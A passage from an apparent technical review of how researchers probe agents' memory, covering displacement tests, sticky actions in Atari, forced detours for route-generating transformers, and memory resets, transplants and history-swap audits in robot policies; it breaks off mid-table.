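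The researchers compared five agents with different kinds of memory. The recurrent agent compresses its past into an internal state that it updates at each step. The hierarchical agent encodes its history of views, and the topological agent builds a graph of places. The topo-metric agent combines such a graph with a local overhead map. StratXplore, the researchers' own system, also stores scores for directions it hasn't tried and a record of objects it has seen. The last four columns give the change in success rate, in percentage points.

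| Memory | Success without kidnapping | Visited place | Correct route | Within three steps | Random nearby place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 63% | −9 | −6 | −12 | −30 |
| Hierarchical | 66% | −9 | −7 | −8 | −24 |
| Topological | 72% | −7 | +2 | −3 | −22 |
| Topo-metric | 75% | −5 | +1 | −4 | −18 |
| StratXplore | 76% | −4 | +3 | −2 | −13 |

The recurrent agent lost nearly half of its successes when moved to a random nearby place. It also did worse after a move onto the correct route, while the three agents with graphs did slightly better. Gopinathan and colleagues suggest that the weaker agents keep repeating their earlier actions. This would match the ants' behaviour, but success rates can't confirm it, because an agent that continued on its old course, one that wandered and one that stopped immediately would all count as failures.

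The agents also differ in the actions available to them, not only in memory. The researchers report that the recurrent and hierarchical agents choose only among neighbouring places, whereas the agents with graphs can jump back to any place they have seen but not explored. Moving an agent onto the correct route made the recurrent and hierarchical agents do worse and the agents with graphs do better, so the wider choice of actions may explain the gain. Another complication is that the instructions describe a route from the original start, so even an agent with perfect memory could find that the next sentence doesn't match its surroundings.

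Two more tests would narrow the explanations. To see whether an agent repeats its old course, researchers could compare its first few moves after it is moved with those it makes from the same point in an unperturbed run. To see how hard the task is from the new place, they could start a fresh copy there with the same instructions and an empty memory. If the fresh copy succeeds more often than the moved agent, the moved agent's memory is hurting its performance.

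A language-model agent can also notice that it has been moved and still not act on it. *Guide-LLM* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated guide for people with visual impairments, built around OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. At each stop, the guide compares its camera image with a stored image of where it should be. If the two differ too much, it searches its images of the whole building. The team moved the guide partway through 50 runs. It detected the error in 90% of them and recovered in 72%. In some runs it noticed the mismatch but continued along the old path, so continuing doesn't prove that an agent failed to perceive the move.

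### Sticky actions in Atari games

A tester can easily override an agent's actions in Atari games. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on these games, almost every game originally played out identically whenever the agent repeated the same actions. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a sequence and ignoring the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with a program called the Brute, which stores the histories it has tried and replays the best one.

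They then added sticky actions, which make the game repeat the previous action with probability ς at each time step instead of carrying out the new one. The probability that a new action is delayed by exactly k steps is ςᵏ(1 − ς), although the paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped. At the recommended setting of ς = 0.25, 75% of new actions take effect immediately and about 19% are one step late. A memorised sequence that changes action ten times has a probability of 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of playing out exactly on time.

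With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN, which chooses its actions from recent screens, went from 3,501 to 3,123 in Asterix and from 673 to 687 in Space Invaders. Machado and colleagues conclude that stickiness substantially affected only the Brute. This slightly understates the effect on their third method, a simpler learner with hand-designed visual features, whose scores fell by 18% and 19% in the same games.

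These scores come from agents that also trained with sticky actions, so they show only that the Brute can't learn a good policy in such a game. Testing a finished agent for a memorised sequence requires training it without sticky actions and adding them afterwards. Machado and colleagues reproduce an earlier experiment of this kind by Hausknecht and Stone, in which agents that had memorised their play did much worse under several mild disturbances than agents trained with some randomness.

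Starting each game after a random number of idle steps prevents the simplest memorised play, but the game is still deterministic after that, and Brute-like methods still score well. Replacing actions with random ones disrupts memorised sequences throughout the game, but it can also kill a competent player. In Q\*bert, one wrong jump sends the character off a pyramid. An agent watching the screen should be able to correct an override. With sticky actions, for example, a player can cancel a risky move before the character reaches the edge.

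*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added sticky actions to three agents that had learned Breakout without them, and their policies broke down at ς = 0.25. The average number of active neurons in the layer under study hardly changed, from 22.0 without stickiness to 21.7 with it. One of the three agents nevertheless scored as high as 130, while agents trained with sticky actions typically scored 50 to 65. An agent can therefore score low after an override because its timing is poorly calibrated, even though it still registers what is on the screen.

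Memorised play is still feasible in deterministic games. *Frog Soup* (2025) searched for action sequences in Frogger by copying the game at every frame, and estimated that a simple fixed policy could score 32 to 36. But training now routinely includes sticky actions. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), for example, uses them on 57 games. An agent trained with them from its first episode has already learned to cope with them, so a tester needs a different override to surprise it.

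Sticky actions also fail to disrupt some shortcuts. *STORI* (2025), a classification of randomness in game environments, notes that they affect only what the agent's actions can influence. A policy that times its actions by an on-screen clock would still work, because the clock doesn't depend on what the agent does.

### Forced detours for a route-generating model

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) overrode the choices of models that give driving directions in Manhattan. The models are transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each receives a starting point and a destination, then produces one turn at a time. One was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with some variation, and one on random walks through the streets. All three almost always produced legal turns.

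At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn. They made sure the destination could always still be reached in fewer than 100 moves. The forced turn appeared in the model's record of the trip, so the model had enough information to work out its new position. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
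|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with variation | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

When the researchers forced the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the random-walk model fell further, to 0.93 at 50% and 0.51 at 75%. The two shortest-route models did about as badly as before.

In the 1% column, the shortest-route model failed on 31% of trips. The chance of at least one replacement on a 32-turn trip is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27%, so if the model's trips were about that long, a single override was usually enough to make it fail. Vafa and colleagues attribute such failures to incoherent internal maps. They found a similar contrast in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games was nearly perfect despite detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

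The diagnosis was wrong for the random-walk model. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the same network. They edited the model's internal representation of its current intersection, which in effect moved the model without changing the recorded trip, and checked whether its next turn suited the new location. The edit worked in most trials for 94% of the intersections they could test. It worked for only 15% in the shortest-route model, so the original diagnosis may still hold for that model.

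Beckmann and colleagues then repeated the harshest detour test on 10,000 trips. The random-walk model made an illegal move on 25.6% of them and stopped in the wrong place on another 10.7%. Its internal signal for the current intersection did not drop noticeably more after a forced turn than after one it had chosen, although the team did not match the two groups of turns for difficulty. The failures came from repeated forced turns, which put the model in situations where it had already made at least 40 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such situations made up 32.3% of the detour test and 0.4% of ordinary trips like those in training. In these situations, the signal weakened, the codes for other intersections interfered with it, and the model lost track of its location even though its map was still intact.

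Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised success in the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports the explanation, but more than a quarter of trips still failed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the taxi task to compare training methods, so whether a model has a bad map or has lost track of its position still matters for interpreting its scores. A tester who forces one turn per trip, at varying points, can measure the effect of the override before accumulated detours put the model in unfamiliar situations.

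## Resetting, weakening or transplanting the agent's memory

Displacement changes the agent's surroundings and leaves its memory alone. The complementary test leaves the surroundings alone and changes the memory.

A tester can change the agent's memory in three ways. Resetting returns the memory to its starting value. Weakening shrinks it, cuts off its older part or makes it harder to read. Transplanting replaces it with a memory saved from another run.

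Resetting the memory requires the least access to the agent. With a recurrent network, the tester calls the same reset that the training code uses between episodes. With a language-model agent, opening a new session partway through the task can be enough. Weakening the memory usually means changing numbers inside the network while it runs. Transplanting requires saved memories that the agent can read, and these normally have to come from the same network because separately trained networks may encode the same fact differently.

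### A robot hand that learns about its cube

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues wiped the memory of an LSTM network that controlled a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI. They had trained the network entirely in simulation, varying the cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and other physical properties across simulations. The network never received these values, so it could infer them only from how the cube moved.

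The team ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times, each time bringing a different face to the top. The first flip was the slowest. Flips eventually took about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first. This speed-up could mean that the network was learning about the cube, but the hand might also have worked the cube into a better position. The team therefore perturbed the trials after the 10th and 30th flips, in one of three ways:

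- **Hidden-state reset.** They wiped the network's memory and left the cube and the physics alone. The next flip took much longer, and then the times fell again.
- **Resampled dynamics.** They drew new physical properties and left the memory alone. Flip times rose and recovered in a similar way, but the hand failed more often than after a reset, probably because it kept making movements that suited the old physics.
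- **Broken joint.** They disabled one joint at random. The failure rate jumped and then gradually declined.

The delay after a reset was much smaller than the delay on the first flip. In both cases the network has no information about the cube, but at the start of a trial the cube also lies in a random position, while after a reset it already sits well in the hand. The delay after a reset is therefore a better measure of how much the memory helped than the delay on the first flip. The cube's good position also explains why the hand almost never failed after a reset.

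After a joint broke mid-trial, the hand's performance never quite caught up with its performance in trials where the joint was broken from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the network may have locked in information about an intact hand, or that the comparison trials may have been ahead because they had at least ten more flips of experience with the broken joint. Wiping the network's memory when the joint breaks would help to distinguish between these explanations. If old information was slowing the hand's recovery, the wipe should speed it up.

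The timing results also depend on which trials enter the average. Suppose flips take 4 seconds in 100 worlds and 6 seconds in 100 harder worlds, so the average is 5 seconds. If the hand drops the cube in 80 of the harder worlds, the average over the remaining trials falls to about 4.3 seconds, although no flip has become faster. This lower average would look like learning, or like recovery if it came after a perturbation. Akkaya and colleagues therefore averaged flip times only over trials that reached all 50 flips, and plotted failures separately.

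This filter doesn't remove every bias, because trials that survive a harsh perturbation probably come from easier worlds than trials that never faced one. This bias is small for the memory reset, which caused almost no failures, and larger for the broken joint.

The reset shows that the network was using something in its memory, but not what. To find out, the team trained small separate networks to predict physical properties from the LSTM's state. Predictions of whether the cube was larger than average began near chance and rose to over 80% correct, while predictions about its mass reached only 50–60%. These predictions can show that the memory contains information, but not that the hand uses it.

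### Wiping the memory when the agent can't rebuild it

The robot hand could relearn the cube's properties by flipping it a few more times. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, Fan and Obst (2026) wiped an agent's memory when it had no such opportunity. Their simulated robot arm defends a goal in air hockey, and the puck disappears from its observations for up to 400 milliseconds.

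With the longest of these blackouts, the agent saved 96.0% of 225 shots. When Fan and Obst erased its recurrent state just as the puck vanished, it saved 50.2%. They also trained a policy without memory, which saved 90.7% of shots with no blackout and 33.3% with a 400-millisecond one. Memory therefore helps in this task mainly while the puck is hidden.

Fan and Obst state in a figure caption that erasing the memory while the puck is visible has no effect. Their text doesn't describe such a trial, and the reset never happened in their runs without a blackout. The claim is still plausible, because the agent could rebuild its memory almost at once from new observations. It never receives the puck's speed, but it could estimate the speed from a few positions, which arrive every 20 milliseconds.

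### Weakening a memory by degrees

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made a much gentler change. Their agents played Atari games using an LSTM. The researchers shrank the LSTM's cell state, the vector that carries information from step to step, by 1% and measured how much the agent's preferences among actions changed. In simplified form, the measure is:

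S = ½ ‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0.99m)‖²

Here o is the current observation, m is the memory, and π gives a score for each possible action. A large S means the choice of action is sensitive to the memory at that moment.

In Pong and Breakout, S was highest just before the ball reached the paddle. In Space Invaders the pattern was less clear. The peaks suggest that the agents use their memory of the ball's path to time the hit, but Greydanus and colleagues call the result preliminary, because the agents might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Also shrinking the signal from the current image by 1% would have allowed a comparison. S measures only the effect on the action scores, so it doesn't show whether the agent would have missed the ball.

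*Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that addresses both problems. The agent is a transformer with two memories, a buffer of up to 32 recent steps and a four-vector summary of everything earlier. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches the same dark room for a hidden key and then a hidden door. In another, it watches a stream of cards and reports how many of a given category have appeared.

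A transformer gives each stored item a score and converts the scores into weights that determine how much the item contributes. Wang and colleagues subtracted a number β from the summary's scores, which left the summary intact but made it harder to read. If the summary normally receives a share p of the weight, its new share is:

p e^(−β) / (p e^(−β) + 1 − p)

A summary's weight drops from half to about 12% when β is 2, and to zero when β is infinite. Performance on both tasks fell further as β increased. Blocking the earlier steps in the buffer reduced performance about as much as blocking the summary, so the agent depended on both memories.

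A tester can also remove only the agent's older memories. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) did this in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, with agents that navigate unfamiliar houses while sensing only their own movement. At every step, the researchers rebuilt the agent's memory from its last k observations, starting from an empty state. With k = 1, the agent almost never reached its goal. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. This test needs only a log of observations and a copy of the network.

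### Transplanting a memory into another agent

Wijmans and colleagues also transplanted memories. They gave the original agent's final memory to a second agent, the probe, which had the same design but was trained separately. They then sent the probe from the same start to the same goal. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, with failed trips counted as zero. It was 62.9% for the original agent, which reached its goal in 95.1% of trips, and 85.0% for the probe.

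The probe left out detours in the first agent's route and took shortcuts through places the first agent had never visited. It did equally well in the opposite direction, from the goal back to the start. The memory therefore seems to contain something like a map. The team had more trouble recovering the first agent's past positions from the memory when those positions lay on a loop, so the memory also seems to omit loops in the agent's path. This may be part of the reason the probe left the detours out.

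Two controls show how much the transplanted memory contributed. In one, the probe started with an empty memory. In the other, it started with the memory of an untrained network that the researchers had led along the first agent's route. The untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one, and the trained agent's memory beat both by 13 points of efficiency and 4 points of success. The probe led the first agent by 22 points of efficiency, so about 9 of those points must have another source, perhaps the probe's own training.

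The probe learned during training to read these memories, so the experiment shows what the memory contains but not whether the first agent would have used it in the same way.

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by putting memories back into the network that produced them. Their maze agents normally took about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route. Agents that began an episode with the hidden state of an agent that had already settled typically took about 50.

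Li and colleagues then found the parts of the hidden state that correlated most strongly with the agent's routes. The agents still took about 50 steps when they randomised everything else, but about 250 again when they randomised only the route-related parts. Both edits scrambled part of the memory, so the extra steps came from losing specific information and not from scrambling in general.

Wang and colleagues replaced an agent's summary mid-task with one that the same network had written in a different room. On its next attempt, the agent was far more likely to go first to where the key had been in that room. In the card task, it reported the counts from the other stream of cards until it next rewrote its summary. These errors are more informative than a fall in the score, because a merely confused agent would be unlikely to go to that particular wrong place.

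For the rest of the dark-room task, agents given the wrong summary by transplant also reached fewer doors than agents whose summary the researchers had cleared once. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports the opposite order for language-model agents that save notes in files, a form of external memory. Blanking the notes after the agent's context was first replaced lowered success by 14.1 percentage points on average, and substituting notes from another task in the same environment lowered it by 11.5. The substituted notes may have contained some advice useful in both tasks.

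A transplant that also keeps the present observation identical is a history swap, which Zhang, Xiang and Chen used with their block-and-trays robot.

### When a new cue cancels the old one

An agent that retains information well may still fail to replace it when it goes out of date. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests this with the Endless T-Maze, a chain of corridors. Each corridor begins with a new cue for the turn at its end, and the earlier cues no longer matter. The tester needs no access to the agent's memory, because the agent has to overwrite the old cue itself. Training the agent on several corridors also makes its result easier to interpret than its response to a surprise second cue in an ordinary T-maze.

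The table shows the share of episodes that agents completed when corridor lengths varied randomly up to 10 cells. The LSTM learns what to forget. Fast and Forgetful Memory lets stored traces fade, and Stable Hadamard Memory learns which parts of its memory to strengthen or suppress. GTrXL is a transformer that keeps a cache of its past.

| Memory design | 1 corridor | 3 corridors | 10 corridors |
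|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Fast and Forgetful Memory | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stable Hadamard Memory | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| GTrXL | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

If each cue is random, an agent that guesses completes one corridor half the time and three corridors 12.5% of the time. GTrXL did little better. Since it didn't reliably retain even one cue, we can't learn much from its scores about its ability to replace one. Shchendrigin and colleagues suggest that GTrXL trains poorly when rewards are rare.

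Fast and Forgetful Memory's results are harder to explain, because it retained one cue perfectly but never completed three corridors. An agent that kept following the first cue would still succeed a quarter of the time, when all three cues agreed, so a score of zero suggests an additional problem, such as turning in the wrong place. When every corridor was exactly 10 cells long, the same design completed three and five corridors every time, so it could replace a cue when the timing was predictable. Recording each turn alongside the current and previous cues would show what went wrong.

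Shchendrigin and colleagues credit the LSTM's success to its learned forgetting. A simpler recurrent network without this mechanism succeeded in far fewer settings, which supports their explanation. But in the easiest version of their second task, Color-Cubes, the LSTM solved only 52% of episodes, while the three other designs with memory solved all of them. Every agent scored zero in the two harder versions, where coloured cubes jump to new places, so those results can't be used to rank the designs.

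Old information also seems to have interfered with performance in the dark-room task. Wang and colleagues changed the room's layout every 500 steps without clearing the agent's memory. The agent with the four-vector summary reached a door in 34% of the new layouts. An agent trained without a summary did so in 72%, although it couldn't remember how to get back. The old summary may have led the first agent to places where the key or door used to be. Clearing the summary whenever the layout changes would test this.

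### What a drop in performance means

The size of the performance drop after a wipe doesn't show how much a task requires memory. When Wang and colleagues cleared their agent's summary at every opportunity, it did worse on the card task than an agent trained without a summary, because it had learned to rely on its summary and hadn't learned the alternative strategy. In a T-maze, clearing the summary left the agent no better than one that always turns the same way. A wipe or transplant can also disrupt an agent just by creating an internal state that never occurs in normal running.

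Wiping an agent's memory can improve its performance. Wang and colleagues trained agents on tasks of at most 500 steps, then ran them for 4,000 steps of repeated attempts at one maze. One design, Memo, keeps adding summaries to its memory and never deletes any. It reached an average of 1.8 goals in the last 500 steps, compared with 22.2 when the researchers wiped its memory at every attempt.

Agents can also be sensitive to memories they don't need. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built two versions of each game, one showing everything relevant on the screen and the other hiding part of it. The current screen is enough to play the fully visible version well, yet across seven memory designs, the agents' estimates of future reward in that version depended on much earlier screens. Unfamiliar events could also affect the agents' behaviour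 long afterwards. A change in behaviour after a memory edit therefore shows that the memory influences the agent, but not whether that influence is useful.

### What a harmless reset proves

If an agent behaves as before after a memory wipe, there are three possible explanations. It may not have been using the erased information, it may have had another copy (such as its position in the corridor, a notes file or a second internal memory), or it may have regained the information before it had to act. A further test can help tell these explanations apart.

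| Explanation | Further test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The information was unused | Just before the decision, transplant a memory from a run with the opposite cue | The agent's choice doesn't change |
| The information was stored elsewhere | Wipe the memory and disturb the other store in the same run | The agent fails or follows the disturbed store |
| The agent quickly regained the information | Wipe the memory immediately before the decision, or hide the source of the information after the wipe | The agent fails |

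An agent that repeats a familiar routine is especially likely to recover quickly. Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance, tracked the distance δ between them, and calculated λ, the average of log(δₜ₊₁/δₜ). When λ is negative, the two runs converge. At λ = −0.01, for example, the distance halves about every 69 steps. Trained agents mostly had negative values, while untrained networks had positive ones. Larger disturbances to the hidden state also faded quickly as the agent returned to its usual cycle. A tester who looks only at the end of a long episode could therefore miss the effect of wiping the agent's memory.

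An agent whose memory has been wiped can also choose correctly by luck. If it always turns left when its memory is empty, a tester who tries only the "left" cue will see no effect. The tester should therefore wipe the memory after each possible cue and report the results for each cue separately.

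## Swapping the past while holding the present fixed

Zhang, Xiang and Chen built their Counterfactual Memory Audit around the history swap, which changes an agent's past but not its present. They audited the block-and-trays task, among others, and call it Put Back because the robot has to return a block to its original tray.

### Two pasts and one present

The audit has four steps:

1. The researchers create two histories. The robot takes the block from tray 0 in one and from tray 1 in the other. Both histories use only movements that belong to the task, and the policy stores each in its memory in the normal way.
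2. They bring both histories to the same present and check that it is identical. The check covers the camera images, joint positions, instruction, most recent commands, controller state and clocks, as well as the physical scene. If it fails, they drop the pair before finding out what the policy would do.
3. They ask the policy for its next action once with each memory. The policy uses random numbers to generate actions, so both queries share a random seed. They then repeat the two queries with other seeds.
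4. They save each action and score it twice, once as if the block had come from tray 0 and once as if it had come from tray 1. The policy has no access to the scoring.

The histories have to be possible ones because a policy might react to a nonsensical memory simply because it is strange.

### Sensitivity, choice, value and reliability

The researchers then check whether changing the memory changes the action, whether each memory leads to the correct tray, whether the matching memory brings the block closer to that tray, and whether the policy chooses correctly with both memories under every seed.

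Let a₀ and a₁ be the actions that the policy chooses with the memories of tray 0 and tray 1. Each is a short sequence of commands. The first three questions have a formula each, averaged over all pairs and seeds:

- Sensitivity: S = average of d(a₀, a₁)
- Choice: F = average of ½ [Y₀(a₀) + Y₁(a₁)]
- Value: U = average of ½ [V₀(a₀) − V₀(a₁) + V₁(a₁) − V₁(a₀)]

d is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of commands. Y₀(a) is +1 if action a heads for tray 0, −1 if it heads for tray 1, and 0 if it is ambiguous. Y₁ is the same with the trays exchanged. V₀ and V₁ measure how much closer the block gets to each tray, as a share of the distance between the trays. An action counts as choosing a tray only if it makes at least 0.05 more progress toward that tray than toward the other. Reliability is the number of pairs in which the policy makes no wrong or ambiguous choice.

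In an invented pair with one seed, suppose the policy sends two commands to one joint. They are 0.3 and 0.4 with the memory of tray 0, and 0.3 and 0.2 with the memory of tray 1. Then S = √((0² + 0.2²) / 2) ≈ 0.14. Suppose the block moves as follows:

| Memory | Progress toward tray 0 | Progress toward tray 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tray 0 | 0.20 | −0.10 | Tray 0, correct |
| Tray 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | Tray 0, wrong |

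For this pair, F = ½ (1 − 1) = 0 and U = ½ (0.20 − 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.10) = 0.11. The second memory weakened the movement toward tray 0 without redirecting it to tray 1. The pair therefore passes on sensitivity and value but fails on choice and reliability. A policy that ignored its memory and always went to tray 0 would also score F = 0, because it would be right for one of the two memories.

### Changed actions and wrong trays

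Zhang and colleagues mainly audited Mem-0, a policy with separate memory components that *RMBench* (2026) introduced along with nine simulated tasks. Besides Put Back, they examined Swap, in which the robot exchanges two identical blocks by way of a third, empty tray and then presses a button. *MemBodied* (2026) explains that the current image is not enough for such a task because the exchange takes three moves and the finished layout looks the same as the starting one. Zhang and colleagues audited Swap after the robot had lifted a block and before it chose an empty tray.

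| Measure | Put Back | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes completed | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Pairs whose action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Sensitivity, S | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct-choice rate | 0.729 | 0.5 |
| Choice, F | 0.529 | 0 |
| Value, U | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

In Swap, the policy's action differed between the two memories in every pair, but the policy chose the same tray with both. Sensitivity was slightly higher than in Put Back, so a tester who measured only the size of the change would have concluded that memory mattered more in Swap, even though it never affected the choice of tray there.

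The results for Put Back are more mixed. Each pair contributed six decisions, one for each combination of two memories and three seeds, for a total of 384. F equals twice the correct share plus the ambiguous share minus one, so the published figures imply about 280 correct choices, 77 wrong and 27 ambiguous.

Most of the unreliability came from one of the scene's four possible targets. The policy chose correctly in 11.5% of decisions at that target and in 86.5% to 97.9% at the other three. These percentages fit 96 decisions per target, which would put the weakest target in 32 of the 64 pairs. Only 11 decisions there were correct, so at most three of those 32 pairs can have been fully reliable, and at least 29 of the 44 unreliable pairs involved that target. The policy seems to have a specific weakness at that target more than a generally poor memory. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern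 in a held-out set of pairs, but they never varied the target's location on its own, so they don't claim that the location causes the failures.

A policy that never used its memory at the audited moment in Swap still completed 19 of 20 ordinary episodes, which is harder to explain. The researchers could not exactly recreate the 24 audited situations in ordinary runs, so the policy may rarely face the choice they present. It may also correct a wrong choice with later moves.

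Memory does matter elsewhere in Swap. The researchers assigned 36 episodes to have their memory cleared partway through, and only 6 succeeded, compared with 26 when they left the memory alone. Restoring one 4,096-byte component, called the anchor, raised the number of successes to 20. Rebuilding the whole memory did no better, because the rest of it, a window of 30 recent observations, had already refilled. An audit of one decision therefore can't show whether a whole task depends on memory.

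The researchers ran an automatic detector on 96 unperturbed episodes to measure how often a policy faces such decisions in normal operation. It found the audited type of decision in 86 episodes and classified 52 as correct, 12 as wrong and 22 as ambiguous. Worse decisions were correlated with a lower rate of final success, but this doesn't show that they caused it. In two held-out comparisons, the audit predicted no better than strong, simpler baselines. The audit is more useful for diagnosing a decision than for predicting how well a policy will do.

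### History swaps during ordinary runs

The constructed test scores one short sequence of commands. To see whether memory also determines where the robot ends up, Zhang and colleagues swapped histories during ordinary Put Back runs and let the robot finish. They picked the moment of the swap using a rule fixed in advance and replaced only the policy's record of the past, either with a reconstruction of the run's own history or with the history of a donor run that had the opposite target.

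The team reinstalled a run's own history as the sham perturbation. They tested Mem-0 and a second policy, which *BridgeVLA++* (2026) presents as a 3D manipulation system that can reason over past observations.

| History installed | Mem-0 | BridgeVLA++ |
|---|---|---|
| Own history: runs that succeeded | 47 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Opposite history: runs that succeeded | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Opposite history: runs that headed for the donor's target | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

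In the one failure after a sham swap, the robot headed for the correct tray but didn't complete the movement. The last row of the table is the most informative because every run went to the donor's target, which would not have happened if the swap had simply broken the policy.

These results look much better than 20 reliable pairs out of 64. One reason may be that the robot had reached these situations by itself, whereas the researchers had constructed the earlier ones. Another is that the test measured which tray the robot finally committed to, so a wrong first movement didn't count against it.

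### A false negative

The constructed test can be misleading on its own. BridgeVLA++ acted differently when given the same present with two different memories, but all 96 outcomes were ambiguous and U was −0.0026. In full runs, however, it followed the swapped history every time, so a tester who used only the constructed test might have wrongly concluded that its memory doesn't guide its choice of tray.

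The timing of the readout probably explains part of this gap. In further Mem-0 runs, the researchers swapped histories either early or later, when the robot grasped the block at the centre. After the early swap, every immediate readout was ambiguous, but all 24 runs with each type of history later went to the target in the installed history. After the later swap, 21 of 24 immediate readouts already matched that target.

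An ambiguous readout can mean that the policy hasn't yet started to act on its decision. Scoring ambiguity as an error, or as evidence that the policy doesn't use its memory, would hide this, so the tester should let some runs continue to the end.

### Was it the content of the memory?

Clearing the memory shows what happens when the policy loses its history without receiving another. Swapped runs behaved differently from cleared ones, which suggests that a swap does more than destroy useful information. Mem-0's first sustained movement was toward the donor's target more often after a swap than after a clearing, by 58 percentage points at the early stage and 67 at the later one. Cleared runs succeeded in 5 of 24 cases at the early stage and 6 of 24 at the later one. These runs still had some memory, because the policy kept storing new observations after the clearing.

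The policy might also respond to some irrelevant difference between the histories. For example, a robot that fetched a block from a different tray also moved along a different path. Zhang and colleagues therefore made two versions of the history for each origin, with mirror-image detours. The detours required the same number of memory updates and ended in the same present.

Across 48 pairs, the correct-choice rate was 0.753 with one detour and 0.757 with the other. The 90% confidence interval for the detour's effect on choice lay entirely within 10 percentage points of zero, a limit the researchers had set beforehand. This is stronger evidence that the effect is small than a nonsignificant difference alone would be, but the researchers limit their conclusion to these two detours.

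They also calibrated the audit on cases with known answers. A controller with direct access to the correct tray scored F = 1 and chose correctly in both directions in all 48 pairs. When they reused one action for both memories, F and U were zero. The formulas guarantee this result, so it checks the calculation but doesn't measure the audit's false positive rate. Two simple policies, one recurrent and one that retrieved stored items, had positive averages even though 21.7% and 10.0% of their individual results, respectively, went against the correct answer. The audit therefore reports reliability for each pair alongside the averages.

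### The audit on a physical robot

The researchers repeated the audit on a two-armed robot after retraining Mem-0's action modules for it. They used two tasks, Put Back and Repick. In Repick, the right object depends on an event the robot has watched. Each task had 32 runs, from eight pairs of histories with two memories and two seeds per pair.

| Result | Put Back | Repick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct target | 6 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
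| Chose the wrong target | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Made no clear choice | 19 of 32 | 17 of 32 |
| Completed the manipulation | 9 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Fully succeeded | 4 of 32 | 5 of 32 |
| Pairs correct in all four runs | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

One run in each task fitted none of the three categories of choice. When the Put Back robot chose, it was right as often as it was wrong. In 16 comparisons with matched seeds, swapping the history moved the robot toward the new origin three times and in the opposite direction three times, and did not change its direction nine times.

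Swapping the memory changed the joint commands by 0.0076 radians, while changing the random seed changed them by 0.0674 radians, about nine times as much. The saved actions were exactly reproducible on a computer, but physical runs from identical histories did not reliably go in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the same gap between changed actions and correct choices that they found in simulation, but the evidence is too weak to establish this. A robot that completes fewer than a third of its manipulations may miss the right target because it handles objects badly, even if it remembers the target. The robot's operators also labelled the runs themselves, without independent blinded scoring. The experiment shows that the audit can run on hardware, but it provides little evidence of how well this policy uses its memory.

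### When the present already contains the answer

A history swap can reveal a policy's use of memory only if the present situation doesn't already determine the action. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) transplanted histories into robot policies that mostly faced situations where it did. Their main subject, Octo-Small, receives the current camera frame and the previous one. They replaced the internal representation of the previous frame with one from another episode and measured how much the predicted action changed, after subtracting the variation caused by random sampling.

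At one of Octo's middle layers, the swap moved the action by 0.087 when the current frame was visible and by 0.141 when it was black. Milder damage to the current frame had no significant effect. At the earliest layer, the swap moved the action by 0.356 even when the current frame was intact, compared with 0.481 when it was black, so Liao and Cao's conclusion that Octo uses history only as a fallback is too strong. A second type of policy, CronusVLA, relied on history less when the current frame was black.

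The previous frame rarely added information to the current one. A simple statistical model could partly reconstruct the previous scene from Octo's internal state (R² = 0.389), but it could recover almost nothing that the current frame didn't also show (R² = 0.019). Only 3 of the 250 pairs of frames contained a possible natural occlusion. Liao and Cao recorded predicted actions without having a robot carry them out. Their result describes what these policies do when they have little need for memory, but the audit concerns decisions that require it.

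### Changes caused by the edit itself

An outcome can also change because the tester has disturbed the memory, whatever the new content is. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, measured this on a task about remembering colours, using 388 matched pairs of runs:

| Change to the stored memory | Outcomes that changed |
|---|---|
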